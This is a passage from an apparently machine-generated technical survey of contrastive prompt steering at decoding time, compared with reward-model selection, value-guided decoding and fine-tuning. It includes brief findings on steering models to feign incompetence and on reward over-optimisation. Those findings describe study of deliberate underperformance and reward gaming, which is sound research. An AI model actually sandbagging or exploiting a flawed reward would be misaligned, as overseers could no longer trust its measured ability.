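A weight of 1 helped every model, by about 3 points on average according to the paper's table, although its text gives 5.2. With a weight of 2, four of the five models did worse than with ordinary prompting. The gain also depended on the wording of the system prompt. Across five phrasings, Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy ranged from 57% to 64% without steering and from 65% to 69% with a weight of 1. The phrasing that did worst without steering did best with it.

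The study's explanation is that the more a task conflicts with being a helpful, capable assistant, the stronger the steering can be. Formatting instructions are close to what the model already does, so a weight of 0.5 to 1 is enough, and a higher weight probably makes the text less coherent. Refusing to help or pretending to be incompetent goes against the model's training and works best with a weight of 1 to 2. The study recommends starting between 0.5 and 1 and raising the weight only if the model still ignores the prompt.

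A test of role-play supports this in part. When told to answer school mathematics problems as a weak student, Qwen-2.5-14B still got 91% right with ordinary prompting, but 31.5% at a weight of 1 and 11% at a weight of 2. The higher weight also lowered the model's accuracy as a strong student, from 92.5% to 75.5%. For Llama, raising the weight from 1 to 2 brought no benefit. Its accuracy as a weak student stayed at 12.5%, while its accuracy as a strong student fell from 75.5% to 65.5%.

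The rule is only a rough guide. Refusing conflicts with Qwen-2.5-7B's training, yet the model did best on OffTopicEval at a weight of 0 when the negative side was the default prompt. The scoring may also explain part of the pattern. A refusal counts even if it is badly worded, so a refusal test can miss damage to the text that a formatting test would detect.

Fluency also rises and then falls in masked diffusion language models, which fill in blanks throughout a text instead of writing from left to right. *Commitment Before Realization* (2026) measures their fluency by perplexity, which is lower when GPT-2 can predict the text more easily. On all seven tasks, perplexity was lowest at a guidance weight of 0.5, and at a weight of 4 it was 3.6 to 11.2 times that minimum. High weights also reduced success on most tasks because the text overshot its target. For activation steering, *Towards Understanding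 Steering Strength* (2026) derives a "sweet spot" where the target tokens are more likely but the model's predictions have not yet collapsed onto a few of them.

### When both branches favour the right answer

Strong steering can suppress a correct answer when the negative branch also gives it a high probability. No probability can exceed 1, so a token's contrast cannot exceed −log p₋. If the right answer has a probability of 0.9 in the negative branch, the answer's contrast is at most 0.11, whatever its probability in the positive branch. A token with a probability of 0.001 in the negative branch can have a contrast of up to 6.9.

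Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024) call this failure "obvious blindness" in *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding*, which studies the version that subtracts a small model's predictions from a large one's. In their example, the clues in a question point to bees. Both models identify bees as an answer, but only the large one also identifies "invertebrates" as a possible answer. The subtraction then ranks "invertebrates" first, although that answer is not fully correct because many invertebrates cannot fly.

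Invented probabilities for three possible answers show how this happens:

| | Bees | Invertebrates | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model (p₊) | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Small model (p₋) | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| Contrast | 0.15 | 2.30 | −1.34 |
| Result with β = 0.5 | 53% | 44% | 4% |
| Result with β = 1 | 29% | 70% | 1% |
| Result with β = 2 | 5% | 95% | 0% |

"Bees" has a positive contrast but still falls behind the answer with probability 0.20 once β exceeds 0.58. In the large model, "Bees" leads that answer by log(0.70/0.20), or 1.25, but its contrast is 2.15 lower, and 1.25/2.15 is 0.58. A plausibility threshold of 0.1 doesn't prevent this because it keeps all three answers.

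Chang and colleagues explain both the usual success of the method and this failure as extrapolation. Suppose that each token's logit changes along a straight line as the logarithm of the model's size increases. Moving from the small model to the large one changes the logit by L₊ − L₋. Continuing in the same direction for β times that distance gives

L₊ + β · (L₊ − L₋) = (1 + β) · L₊ − β · L₋

which is the steering formula. The result is the logit of a hypothetical larger model of size s*, where

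log s* = log s₊ + β · (log s₊ − log s₋)

With Pythia models of 6.9 billion and 70 million parameters, β = 1 imitates a model of about 680 billion parameters, and β = 2 one of about 67 trillion. Extrapolating in a straight line becomes less believable over such distances. "Invertebrates" gains quickly between the small and large models because the small one gives it almost no probability, but it would not keep gaining at that rate in a huge model.

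The proof concerns model size. Chang and colleagues mention variants that extrapolate along other scales, such as the amount of preference data, but they did not test prompts. By analogy, two prompts give two points on a scale of how strongly the model shows a preference, and steering extrapolates beyond the positive one. The relationship may not stay linear there either.

Their remedy, asymptotic probability decoding (APD), extrapolates probabilities along a curve that levels off:

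p(s) = p∞ + a · exp(−b · (s − d))

Here s is the logarithm of the model's size, p∞ is the probability that an infinitely large model would give the token, and a, b and d set the shape of the curve. For a token whose probability rises with size, the method fits the curve to one minus the probability. Models of intermediate size provide more points for the fit. Running all these models for every token would be slow, so Chang and colleagues fine-tune the small model until subtracting its output from the large model's yields roughly p∞. Generation then takes the same amount of compute as ordinary contrastive decoding.

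The results fit this diagnosis, since APD helped most where questions were easy. On QASC, a set of science questions, Pythia-6.9B's perplexity on the correct answers (lower is better) was 5.70 alone, 5.69 with ordinary contrast and 5.02 with APD when the prompt included the relevant facts. Without the facts, APD was no improvement over ordinary contrast, at 7.77 against 7.74.

APD requires training and a family of models, and a developer using two prompts has neither. The simplest substitute is a smaller steering weight, which Chang and colleagues also suggest for tasks where linear extrapolation fails. A stricter threshold would remove more alternatives to the obvious answer, but it would also make the text less varied.

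The same loss occurs when one model supplies both branches. *Accept or Repair* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested six models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on questions about a passage, contrasting each model's predictions with and without the passage. When the passage contradicted what the models had memorised, contrast raised the average score from 60.3 to 68.1. When the passage agreed with it, the score fell from 74.7 to 72.6, and 12% of previously correct answers became wrong. Sampling again would also have changed some answers, but fewer. Among answers found in the passage, the losses were larger where the model gave the same answer a higher probability without the passage, so that both branches favoured it.

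The second prompt did less harm when it kept the passage but told the model to ignore it. The overall score on ordinary passages did not change, though 9% of correct answers became wrong. *Two Views, Two Strengths* (2026) separates the effects of the instruction and the passage by giving each its own contrast and weight.

Lee and colleagues steer only when the plain answer looks wrong. Their method keeps the plain answer if it appears in the passage, and otherwise tries up to two contrastive replacements. Scores rose by 12.5 points on contradictory passages and 2.3 on ordinary ones, and only 4 of 24,639 correct answers on ordinary passages became wrong. The strongest weights gave the best overall results with this check, but scored below plain sampling on ordinary passages without it. There is no such simple check for preferences about tone or tact.

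Another safeguard limits where the contrast is applied. *DoubtLess* (2026) steers a model toward shorter reasoning by contrasting a brief instruction with a verbose one. It adds the contrast only while the model is reasoning, and never changes the scores of the tokens that end the reasoning or the text.

### Damage to other abilities

The broadest test of side effects, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026), covers activation steering. It compares 23 methods on Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. It also includes two kinds of prompting and two kinds of fine-tuning, but no method that contrasts next-token predictions.

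Each method had to make the model include a given concept in its replies, and a language model scored from 0 to 2 how clearly the concept appeared. Eleven other measures covered fluency, relevance, knowledge, mathematics, bias, refusals and similar qualities. Yang and colleagues put these on a common scale and averaged the declines.

Side effects generally grew with the strength of the intended effect. On the 9-billion-parameter model, one of the strongest methods raised the concept score by 1.30 points but lowered the other measures by an average of 12% of their range. Any activation method that expressed the concept more strongly than a well-written prompt also caused more damage. This held for over 99% of random weightings of the eleven measures, and for about 90% of weightings dominated by a few measures.

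The technique behind PaLRS, adding the average difference between positive and negative examples, did poorly. On the smaller model with English prompts, it raised the concept score by 0.31 and lowered fluency by 0.26 on a two-point scale, while prompting raised the concept score by 0.96 and lowered fluency by 0.01. For most methods, relevance and fluency fell more in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish than in English.

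Some of the lost relevance comes from the task itself, because the prompts and training examples bring in the concept even where it does not suit the question. A preference for clear or polite answers should interfere less. The results do not measure the damage from token-level contrast, but they make prompting the baseline to beat. Setting the contrast weight β to 0 gives ordinary prompting, so a developer can start there and measure the side effects of each increase.

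### Computation and memory

*Steer Model beyond Assistant* puts the total computation for contrast at roughly double that of standard decoding, because each token needs two forward passes. The base-plus-contrast form adds a third pass. The delay can increase by less than the computation does, because a single model can process both inputs as a batch and read its weights from memory once.

The amount of computation also depends on the length of the second prompt. Lee and colleagues counted all the tokens processed, including prompts, and found that contrast used 1.18 times as many as plain sampling when the second prompt left out the passage, and about twice as many when it included a passage of similar length. Examples of preferred and dispreferred replies can add far more tokens. If a request has 100 tokens and each of the two branches adds 2,000 tokens of examples, the model processes 4,200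 tokens before generating anything. A server can process fixed examples once and reuse the result if they come before the request, but retrieving examples for each request loses most of that saving.

Each branch also needs its own key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens so the model doesn't have to recompute them. In *Thinking by Subtraction* (2026), a contrastive method for reasoning, the second cache is as large as the standard one. For Llama 3.1 8B at 16-bit precision, a cache takes about 0.13 MB per token, so a second branch of 10,000 tokens needs another 1.3 GB. That is small compared with the 16 GB of weights, but a server that handles many conversations at once needs that extra memory for each one.

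### Access to probabilities

The decoder needs the next-token probabilities from both branches and must choose each token itself. Open-weight models allow this, which is why *Steer Model beyond Assistant* tested only those models. The method doesn't work with a service that returns only finished text.

A service that lists only the few most likely tokens at each position gives only part of what the method needs. The tokens with the highest contrasts are often unlikely in the negative branch, so they are the most likely to be missing from that branch's list. The service would also have to let the developer add a chosen token to both replies and continue, possibly with a separate request for every token. Closed services differ in what they provide and change it over time, so a developer should check the current terms for the particular model.

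### Faster contrastive decoding

Speculative decoding can recover much of the lost speed. A small, fast draft model generates several tokens, and the main model checks them all in one pass. A rule for accepting or replacing each token keeps the probability of every output the same as in ordinary decoding.

*Decoupled Contrastive Decoding via Expert-Aligned Drafting* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) adapts this to contrastive decoding. Its drafter imitates only the positive model, and the negative model is used only when checking the drafts. This works because the contrast is usually small. At 81% of positions, the token that contrastive decoding ranked first had a contrast between −1 and 1. Drafters trained to anticipate the contrast did not do consistently better.

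With main models of about 8 billion parameters and greedy decoding, the method was 1.65 to 1.95 times as fast as ordinary contrastive decoding on average. A version that drafts by matching earlier text instead of using a trained drafter was 1.19 to 1.59 times as fast. On a server handling 2 to 56 requests at once, the version with the trained drafter was 1.29 to 1.56 times as fast. Memory use hardly changed, because both models still need their caches.

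Contrast still has a price, since plain decoding can use the same drafter. On mathematics problems with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 1-billion-parameter negative model, the speeds relative to ordinary contrastive decoding were as follows:

| Method | Relative speed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary contrastive decoding | 1.00 |
| Plain decoding | 1.27 |
| Contrastive decoding with the drafter | 1.75 |
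| Plain decoding with the drafter | 2.55 |

The faster contrastive method beats plain decoding without a drafter, but plain decoding with one is still about 46% faster.

Liu and colleagues tested pairs of models rather than two prompts on one model, but the acceptance rule needs only two sets of probabilities, so it should work for prompts too. In the closest case they tested, which paired an instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model with one that was not instruction-tuned, decoding was 1.72 to 1.77 times as fast as ordinary contrastive decoding. Their main tests used weights (β) of 0.1 and 0.5. The rule accepted fewer drafted tokens as the weight rose, so the speedup may be smaller at the weights of 1 to 3 used to change a model's behaviour.

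## Compared with using a reward model at inference time

A developer can also keep the generator frozen and train a second model to score its text. This takes more preparation than writing two prompts, but the preference comes from recorded choices rather than from how the generator responds to a prompt. The two approaches overlap. MCA needs a reward model to build its prompts, and ICDPO uses a contrast to rank finished replies, as a reward model would.

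### Choosing among finished replies

Best-of-N sampling is the simplest method of this kind. The generator writes N replies to the same request, a reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. Only the reward model needs training, usually on thousands of preference pairs. The reward model scores only complete replies, so it doesn't have to predict how an unfinished reply will turn out.

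The method can return only replies that the generator has sampled, so it raises the probability of any reply by at most a factor of N, a limit that steering does not have. With N = 16, a reply's probability can rise from one in a million to at most 16 in a million, however high its score.

Best-of-N also returns a reply when every sample is bad. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, trace this to the reward model's training data, since a preference pair shows which reply is better but not whether either is acceptable. In their experiments, the number of unacceptable replies that best-of-N let through more than doubled as N rose from 1 to 32.

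To fix this, they let annotators reject all the candidates. The reward of a reply is then the log-odds that an annotator would choose it over rejecting everything, so a positive reward means the reply is acceptable. The generator produces replies in small batches and stops once one passes the threshold. A strict setting cut the failures by 70%, and a setting tuned for speed made generation over 22% faster on average in a test on film reviews. A contrast between two prompts also has a zero point, but it means only that both prompts make the reply equally likely.

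### Scoring unfinished replies

A reward model can also guide generation as it happens. At each step, *ARGS* (2024) uses a reward model's scores to choose among the k most likely tokens. But ordinary reward models are trained on complete replies, so their scores for unfinished ones may mean little. Si and colleagues describe DeAL, which adds a weighted score to each token's log-probability and can look a set number of tokens ahead to compute that score.

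A value function is a model that predicts, from any point in a reply, how good the finished reply will be, so the system doesn't have to write the rest to score it. It is trained on replies with known final scores, using every partial reply as an example. *KARL* (2026), a paper on agents that search for information, used a 4-billion-parameter value model to predict whether an attempt would succeed. At each step, the agent's model proposed several continuations and the system kept the one with the highest predicted success.

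For the usual preference-training objective, the right value to predict is

V(text so far) = β · log E[exp(r/β)]

where r is the final reward, E is the average over the frozen model's own continuations and β is the strength of the KL penalty. Multiplying each token's probability by exp(V/β), with V computed after adding that token, and then rescaling gives the exact optimum.

In the earlier example of two-token replies, using this value corrects the choice of first token. With log(p₊/p₋) as the reward and β = 1, exp(V) is 2.125 after A and 1 after B, so the decoder starts with A 68% of the time instead of half. A value function that predicted the plain average reward would not distinguish A from B, because that average is zero after either one.

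### PITA

Preference-guided inference-time alignment (PITA) learns such a guide directly from comparisons, without training a reward model first. Bobbili, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *PITA*, used a guide with 1 billion parameters to steer a frozen Llama 3 8B Instruct. Training works as follows:

1. Start a reply with the current guided model and stop at a random point.
2. From that point, have the frozen model finish the reply once by greedy decoding and several times by sampling.
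3. Record which sampled endings beat the greedy one.
4. Train the guide on all the comparisons so far to predict the chance that an ending will win.
5. Repeat with the improved guide.

During generation, the Bradley–Terry model converts the predicted chance of winning, p, into a reward, log(p/(1 − p)). The decoder multiplies each token's probability by exp(reward/β). With β = 1, a token whose completions win 75% of the time gets a factor of 3, and one whose completions win half the time gets a factor of 1. This is approximate because the exact formula needs the full distribution of outcomes, and the guide predicts only an average.

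Bobbili and colleagues compared PITA with Q#, a value-based method, on the GSM8K school mathematics problems. They trained Q# once with true correctness labels and once with a reward model learned from the preference data:

| | Single answer correct | Majority vote of eight correct | KL from the frozen model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 69.1% | 85.8% | – |
| Q# with a learned reward model | 67.2% | 78.1% | 2.48 |
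| PITA | 77.1% | 86.2% | 6.15 |
| Q# with true labels | 78.4% | 88.1% | 2.65 |

Steering with the learned reward model produced worse answers than no steering. PITA nearly matched the version with true labels on single answers, but with a majority vote it gained only 0.4 points over the unsteered model, and it moved much further from that model. The test automatically ranked correct answers above wrong ones and used another language model, rather than people, to choose between two answers that were both right or both wrong. The result therefore provides little evidence about preferences over tone or tact.

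A second test isolates the ability to look ahead. A GPT-2 model had to find the path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to a given endpoint. The unsteered model picked its first step more or less at random and then followed that branch, so on graphs with three branches it succeeded 33% of the time. PITA raised this to 99.9%, and Q# reached 98.6%. Contrasting two prompts would help at the first step only if one of them already made the right branch more likely.

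### How these methods compare with contrast

| | Contrast of two prompts | Best-of-N | Value-guided decoding | PITA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the preference | The generator's reaction to examples or instructions | Reward model | Model that predicts the final reward | Guide that predicts wins over a greedy ending |
| Data needed | A few examples or a written instruction | Preference pairs | Replies with final scores | Comparisons between sampled endings |
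| When it acts | Every token | After the replies are finished | Every token or every chunk | Every token |
| Looking ahead | Only as far as next-token probabilities reflect it | Sees whole replies | Predicts the outcome | Predicts the outcome |
| Main risk of over-optimisation | A large steering weight | A large N | A weak KL penalty | A weak KL penalty |
| Cost per response | About two forward passes per token | N replies and N scorings | One or more replies plus the value model | One reply plus the guide |

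Extra models also take up memory, which *Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Contrasting Safe and Harmful Distributions* (2024) cites as a drawback of methods that need them. It also notes that methods such as ROSE need handwritten contrasting prompts, which limits how widely these methods apply.

The closest head-to-head test of the two kinds of score comes from Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance*. They compared a trained value function with a log-ratio between two language models, used in the base-plus-contrast form. The log-ratio came from a 7-billion-parameter model before and after DPO, not from two prompts. They applied each score either at every token or in a search that keeps the two best partial replies, extends each in two ways and scores the results every 30 tokens. The table shows how often GPT-4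 Turbo, as judge, preferred the replies to its own, after a correction for length:

| | Llama-2-7b-chat | Llama-2-70b-chat |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 10.0% | 16.9% |
| Log-ratio at every token | 10.1% | 16.1% |
| Log-ratio every 30 tokens | 12.0% | 18.6% |
| Best-of-N with the trained value function | 12.0% | 18.7% |
| Trained value function every 30 tokens | 13.8% | 19.3% |
| Log-ratio at every token, value function every 30 | 16.5% | 20.7% |

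The trained value function worked better for judging longer stretches of text. The log-ratio barely helped at the token level by itself, but adding it to the value function improved the search. In a simpler task, writing positive film reviews with GPT-2 models, the log-ratio helped at every token, while the value function had little effect. Liu and colleagues suggest that sentiment depends on individual words, such as "like" instead of "dislike", whereas summaries depend on wider context.

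The log-ratio was also slower to compute, because it needs two extra forward passes for every token, while the value function runs only at the end of each chunk.

The closest comparison for prompted models is in the ICDPO paper. Song and colleagues found that ICDPO clearly beat two baselines that used a reward model, including best-of-N, when Llama-2-7B-chat had written the demonstrations. Much of that advantage probably came from the demonstrations. No one appears to have compared a token-by-token contrast between two prompts with a value function trained on the same preference pairs.

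### Over-optimising an imperfect score

As N grows, the highest reward-model score among the samples can only rise, but the true quality of the chosen reply may start to fall. A larger pool is more likely to contain a reply whose score is too high, and best-of-N tends to select such replies because it picks the highest score. On personalised tasks, discussed below, this can happen even at small N.

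One remedy is pessimism, which lowers the scores of replies the reward model is uncertain about. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), ordinary best-of-N improved and then declined as N grew, whereas a pessimistic version kept improving. *Whether or Where?* (2026) reports that averaging several reward models helps in some cases. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that another variant removes the problem entirely, but notes that this variant may be too conservative in practice.

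Best-of-N chooses among replies that the frozen model wrote unaided, so the candidates are usually fluent. Guidance during generation also risks unnatural text, because a decoder that searches only for the highest reward can produce text that the frozen model would hardly ever write. *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation* (2026) therefore keeps the KL penalty from preference training.

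Steering with a large weight exploits flaws in the contrast in the same way. A developer can fix a reward model by retraining it on replies it wrongly scored highly, but fixing a faulty contrast requires new prompts or a smaller weight.

### Which preferences selection can learn

These remedies assume that a usable reward model exists. Hanneke and colleagues ask when a system can learn from preference data alone to select good replies. In their setting, every reply is either good or bad, and the frozen model writes a good one with probability at least γ for practically every request. The system draws k replies and must pick a good one with probability at least 1 − ε.

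The first requirement is that the pool contains a good reply. All k samples are bad with probability at most (1 − γ)ᵏ, which is no more than exp(−γk). This falls to ε or below when

k ≥ (1/γ) · log(1/ε)

With γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives 10 × 4.6, or about 46 samples. If good replies are ten times rarer, it gives about 460. The full theorem also allows for mistakes in choosing, so it replaces 1/ε with 2/ε and requires 53 samples in the first case.

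Prompting can reduce the number of samples needed. If a positive prompt raised γ from 0.1 to 0.3, about 15 samples would be enough to expect at least one good reply with the same confidence. Prompting and selection can therefore be combined, with the prompt improving the candidates and a separate model choosing among them.

The second requirement limits the set of preferences the system considers possible. The alignment dimension of this set is the largest number of pairs of replies for which every pattern of winners is consistent with some preference in the set. For such pairs, knowing the winners of all but one gives no information about the last. Hanneke and colleagues prove that selection is learnable exactly when the alignment dimension is finite.

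One of their examples can be thought of as a limit on length. Suppose a reply is good if it is short enough, but the limit varies unpredictably between requests. No amount of data can teach a system the limit for a new request, so a learned rule for accepting or rejecting replies will often be wrong. But choosing the shortest candidate always works if any candidate is good. The alignment dimension is zero, and the system needs no training data.

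This is why their method learns to compare replies instead of scoring each one. It compares every pair in the pool and returns the reply with the most wins. If there are B bad replies and every comparison between a good and a bad reply is correct, each good reply wins at least B times. A bad reply can beat only the other bad ones, so it wins at most B − 1 times.

The guarantee is far from practical. The amount of training data grows with k²/ε, which is about 281,000 for k = 53 samples and ε = 0.01, before other factors. The theory also assumes that every reply is either good or bad, and leaves open whether a learned score with many levels could succeed where an accept-or-reject rule fails.

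### Preferences that no single score represents

Like the Bradley–Terry model, methods that give each reply a single score, including contrast, cannot represent cyclic preferences. Whichever reply in a cycle scores highest, most people would prefer another reply in that cycle.

Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, treat choosing a reply as a game in which two players each propose one and try to win the comparison. Their Best-of-Nash method samples N replies, uses a preference model to estimate each reply's chance of beating each of the others, and computes a Nash equilibrium, which assigns every reply a probability. The system then draws a reply at random with those probabilities. According to the model's estimates, no opponent can beat this strategy more than half the time. If three replies beat one another in a cycle by equal majorities, each gets a probability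 of one third.

They tested the method on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that had gone through instruction training. A language model compared the replies with reference answers, and a draw counted as half a win:

| | Unsteered | Best-of-Nash, N = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| TLDR (summaries) | 62.9% | 73.5% |
| HelpSteer2 (general helpfulness) | 44.1% | 68.8% |
| UltraFeedback (following instructions) | 23.9% | 48.8% |

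Comparing every pair takes a lot of computation, since 64 replies make 2,016 pairs. A second method, Nash Mirror Descent, replaces the exact calculation of the equilibrium with repeated small updates. It scored within about two points of Best-of-Nash on all three datasets, but it needs the same comparisons.

These gains show that selection with a preference model works, but not how much the equilibrium contributes, because the unsteered model used no selection. In theory, the best possible guarantee for general preferences worsens in proportion to how poorly the frozen model covers the possible replies, while the guarantee for a single reward worsens only with the square root of a similar quantity.

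### Personal preferences

A frozen model may already generate replies that suit a user's personal taste but that a general reward model fails to identify. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) sampled up to 64 replies per request from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with information about the user in the prompt. They used nine datasets, covering tasks such as writing headlines, answering personal questions and explaining recommendations, and scored each reply by its overlap with a text the user had written.

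Selecting the best sample by the score itself kept improving results up to 64 samples. The best of four general reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters captured at most 23% of that gain, and less than 12% on eight of the nine datasets. On long answers, the sample that this reward model chose from a larger pool was never better than a single sample. The candidates were all fluent and on topic, so general quality was a poor guide to whose voice they matched.

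The possible gain is probably smaller than it looks, because a selector that can see the user's text will also pick replies that share words with it by chance, which no real selector could predict. Some of the gain is still achievable. Ma and colleagues trained a ranker with about 3 million parameters that reads the generator's internal activations, and it beat all four reward models on every dataset. It also beat them on a second measure of overlap that was not used in training.

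The ranker was also roughly 10,000 times faster at scoring a pool than an 8-billion-parameter reward model, which took about as much computation to score the pool as it took to generate it. The ranker could also guide a single reply token by token, but this usually helped no more than choosing the best of two to four samples, and most of the gain required a full pool.

UserAlign needs no training in advance and instead asks the user to compare replies (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025, *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*). It generates a fixed pool of replies, represents each as a vector with an existing embedding model, and assumes that the user's taste is a set of weights on the vector's components. For each question, the user chooses between the current favourite and the reply that could still turn out to be much better. The system then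 rules out every set of weights inconsistent with the answer. Treating the answers as free of error makes the search fast, but a careless answer can rule out the right weights.

In a study with 960 participants, people who followed their own taste in food preferred UserAlign's choice to GPT-4o's default reply 79% of the time after five comparisons and 86% after ten. They preferred a random reply from the pool only 44% of the time. When the comparisons used randomly chosen pairs, the rates were 73% and 77%. For images, UserAlign's rate was 80% after ten comparisons and 82% after twenty.

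With UserAlign, the user has to answer several questions before getting one reply, and the process starts again with every request. *Drift*, which weights contrasts between written attributes, needs 50 to 100 comparisons at the start but can apply what it learns to later requests.

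## Compared with fine-tuning

Fine-tuning uses computation once to build a preference into the model's weights, while steering uses extra computation for every reply. Few experiments compare the two on the same model. The most direct comparisons come from the papers on MCA, ICDPO and PaLRS, which used models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Those models were released in 2023 and 2024 and are old by the standards of late 2026. In the MCA and ICDPO tests, reward models graded the replies, so the scores only estimate what people would prefer.

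### Steered models against tuned models

MCA contrasts an expert prompt with an adversarial one. Fu and colleagues applied it to untuned models, to models after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the preferred replies, and to models after PPO. They trained a separate PPO model for each objective, and the table averages the scores for helpfulness and harmlessness:

| | HH-RLHF, no contrast | HH-RLHF, with MCA | SafeRLHF, no contrast | SafeRLHF, with MCA |
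|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, untuned | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| Phi-2, SFT | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.36 | 1.16 |
| Phi-2, PPO | 0.72 | 1.05 | 0.92 | 1.25 |
| Llama-2-7b, untuned | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| Llama-2-7b, SFT | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 1.16 |
| Llama-2-7b, PPO | 2.73 | 2.83 | 1.29 | 1.30 |

On Phi-2, contrast without any training slightly beat PPO on both datasets. On Llama-2-7b, PPO was far ahead, scoring 2.73 against 0.50 on HH-RLHF. The results most likely differ because PPO worked poorly on Phi-2. It raised Phi-2's harmlessness score on HH-RLHF only from −0.53 to −0.41, but raised Llama-2-7b's from −0.17 to 2.77. The Phi-2 result therefore shows only that contrast can match a weak training run. The size of PPO's lead on Llama-2-7b is also uncertain, because PPO trains a model to get high scores from a reward model, and a similar reward model was used to grade the replies.

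ICDPO puts good demonstrations in the prompt and uses a contrast to choose among three replies. Song and colleagues compared it with SFT and DPO on HH-RLHF. They trained with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. The tuned models learned from the same teacher's replies that served as ICDPO's demonstrations. In the table, ICDPO includes rejected demonstrations and retrieval:

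| | LLaMA-7B | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Teacher: Llama-2-7B-chat* | | | |
| SFT | 34.7 | 57.6 | 63.4 |
| DPO | 43.0 | 68.3 | 69.3 |
| ICDPO | 51.6 | 69.7 | 73.6 |
| DPO, then choosing by contrast | 48.1 | 71.6 | 71.8 |
| *Teacher: GPT-3.5-turbo* | | | |
| SFT | 19.1 | 52.9 | 76.5 |
| DPO | 30.9 | 95.0 | 86.6 |
| ICDPO | 42.9 | 63.4 | 65.9 |
| DPO, then choosing by contrast | 40.2 | 95.6 | 90.7 |

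With Llama-2-7B-chat as the teacher, ICDPO beat both SFT and DPO on all three models. With GPT-3.5-turbo as the teacher, it beat DPO only on LLaMA-7B, the weakest model, and trailed DPO by 32 points on Llama-2-7B and 21 on Mistral-7B. Mistral-7B fell short mostly in helpfulness. With ICDPO it scored 92 for harmlessness and 40 for helpfulness, compared with 91 and 62 with SFT. Two demonstrations can show a model how to be cautious, but training on many replies seems to teach it more about what makes an answer useful.

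Llama-2-7B's DPO score of 95.0 calls for caution because the model learned from GPT-3.5-turbo, whose own replies scored 89.9. DPO also uses rejected replies, so a model can outscore the one it learns from, but Llama-2-7B may instead have learned habits that the reward model scores too highly.

On a second dataset, which contains synthetic instructions, the result again depended on the quality of the examples. ICDPO beat SFT on all three models when Llama-2-7B-chat wrote the examples. When the examples used the dataset's own replies, SFT beat ICDPO on Mistral-7B by 96 to 72 and on Llama-2-7B by 77 to 72.

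PaLRS involves no reward model, because it steers by adding an average difference in activations and its tests have right answers. La Cava and Tagarelli gave DPO the same 100 preference pairs they used to build the steering direction, and PaLRS scored higher than DPO on every model. Its relative advantage on mathematics averaged 10.4%, ranging from 2.6% for OLMo 2 7B to 20.5% for Mistral 7B. On programming, it ranged from 2.6% to 23.1%. Preparing Llama 3.2 3B for mathematics took about 31 seconds with PaLRS and 300 with DPO.

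This design favours steering. The DPO run made three passes through the 100 pairs in batches of at least eight, so it updated the weights fewer than 40 times, at a learning rate of one millionth. Developers usually train on thousands of pairs. PaLRS also benefited from a grid search, which the 31 seconds probably do not include. The experiment supports steering when only 100 pairs are available, but not when a developer has a full preference dataset. The claim that Drift outperforms RLHF depends on a similar limit of 100 examples.

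### What each approach can do that the other cannot

Fine-tuning can teach a model behaviour that neither of the contrasted prompts produces. Contrasting the prompts only reorders tokens to which the frozen model already assigns enough probability, so it cannot supply words the model has not learned. If the model has barely learned a language, the right words have low probabilities under both prompts, and the plausibility threshold may discard them. Fine-tuning on text in that language can teach the model those words.

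One round of preference training, if optimised exactly, has much the same limit as steering, because the optimum of its usual objective only reweights replies that the reference model can already produce. But each new round can start from the improved model, and supervised fine-tuning can use replies from people or stronger models that the original model would almost never write.

A tuned model also takes no more compute to run than the original, whereas contrast needs a second forward pass for every token. UltraFeedback has about 61,000 pairs, so with replies of 300 tokens, one round of DPO covers about 37 million tokens. Each token takes about as much compute as four forward passes, one through the reference model and the equivalent of three for training. The total is about 150 million passes, so training uses less compute than contrast after roughly 300,000 generated replies of 500 tokens.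 A busy service soon generates that many, but a single user with their own preference may never do so. This estimate leaves out the cost of collecting the pairs, which favours steering, and hardware usually processes training text more efficiently than it generates replies, which favours training.

Steering is more flexible than fine-tuning because a server can keep one set of model weights and use a different pair of prompts for each user, change the steering weight after deployment, or return to the original model by dropping the second prompt. Fu and colleagues compare MCA with other methods for balancing several objectives. Some train a model for every combination of objective weights a user might want, and others train one model per objective and combine them. MCA trains no models, although it still needs a reward model for each objective to build its prompts.

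Fine-tuning can also be flexible. LoRA's added matrices are small, so a server can store many sets and load the one a user needs. A developer who keeps the old weights can also undo the training. Rewards-in-context trains a single model to follow preference scores written in the prompt. But both methods require training before a new preference can take effect, while a new pair of prompts works immediately.

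Fine-tuning can also damage what a model already knows. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (2024) calls full fine-tuning "invasive" for this reason, and mentions the term "alignment tax" for the loss of ability that can follow instruction tuning. The loss depends heavily on the training data. In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization*, training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ordinary replies from a weaker model lowered its score on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, from 80.4% to 75.3%. A different training method, using better replies from weak models, left the score at 80.2%. Steering leaves the stored knowledge intact but can still make the steered answers worse, as the tests of activation steering showed.

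### Tuning a small model to steer a large one

Several methods pay for training once and then use the result as a contrast. In 2023, *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (2023) introduced emulated fine-tuning, which tunes a small model and transfers the change to a large one:

log p(large, untuned) + log p(small, tuned) − log p(small, untuned)

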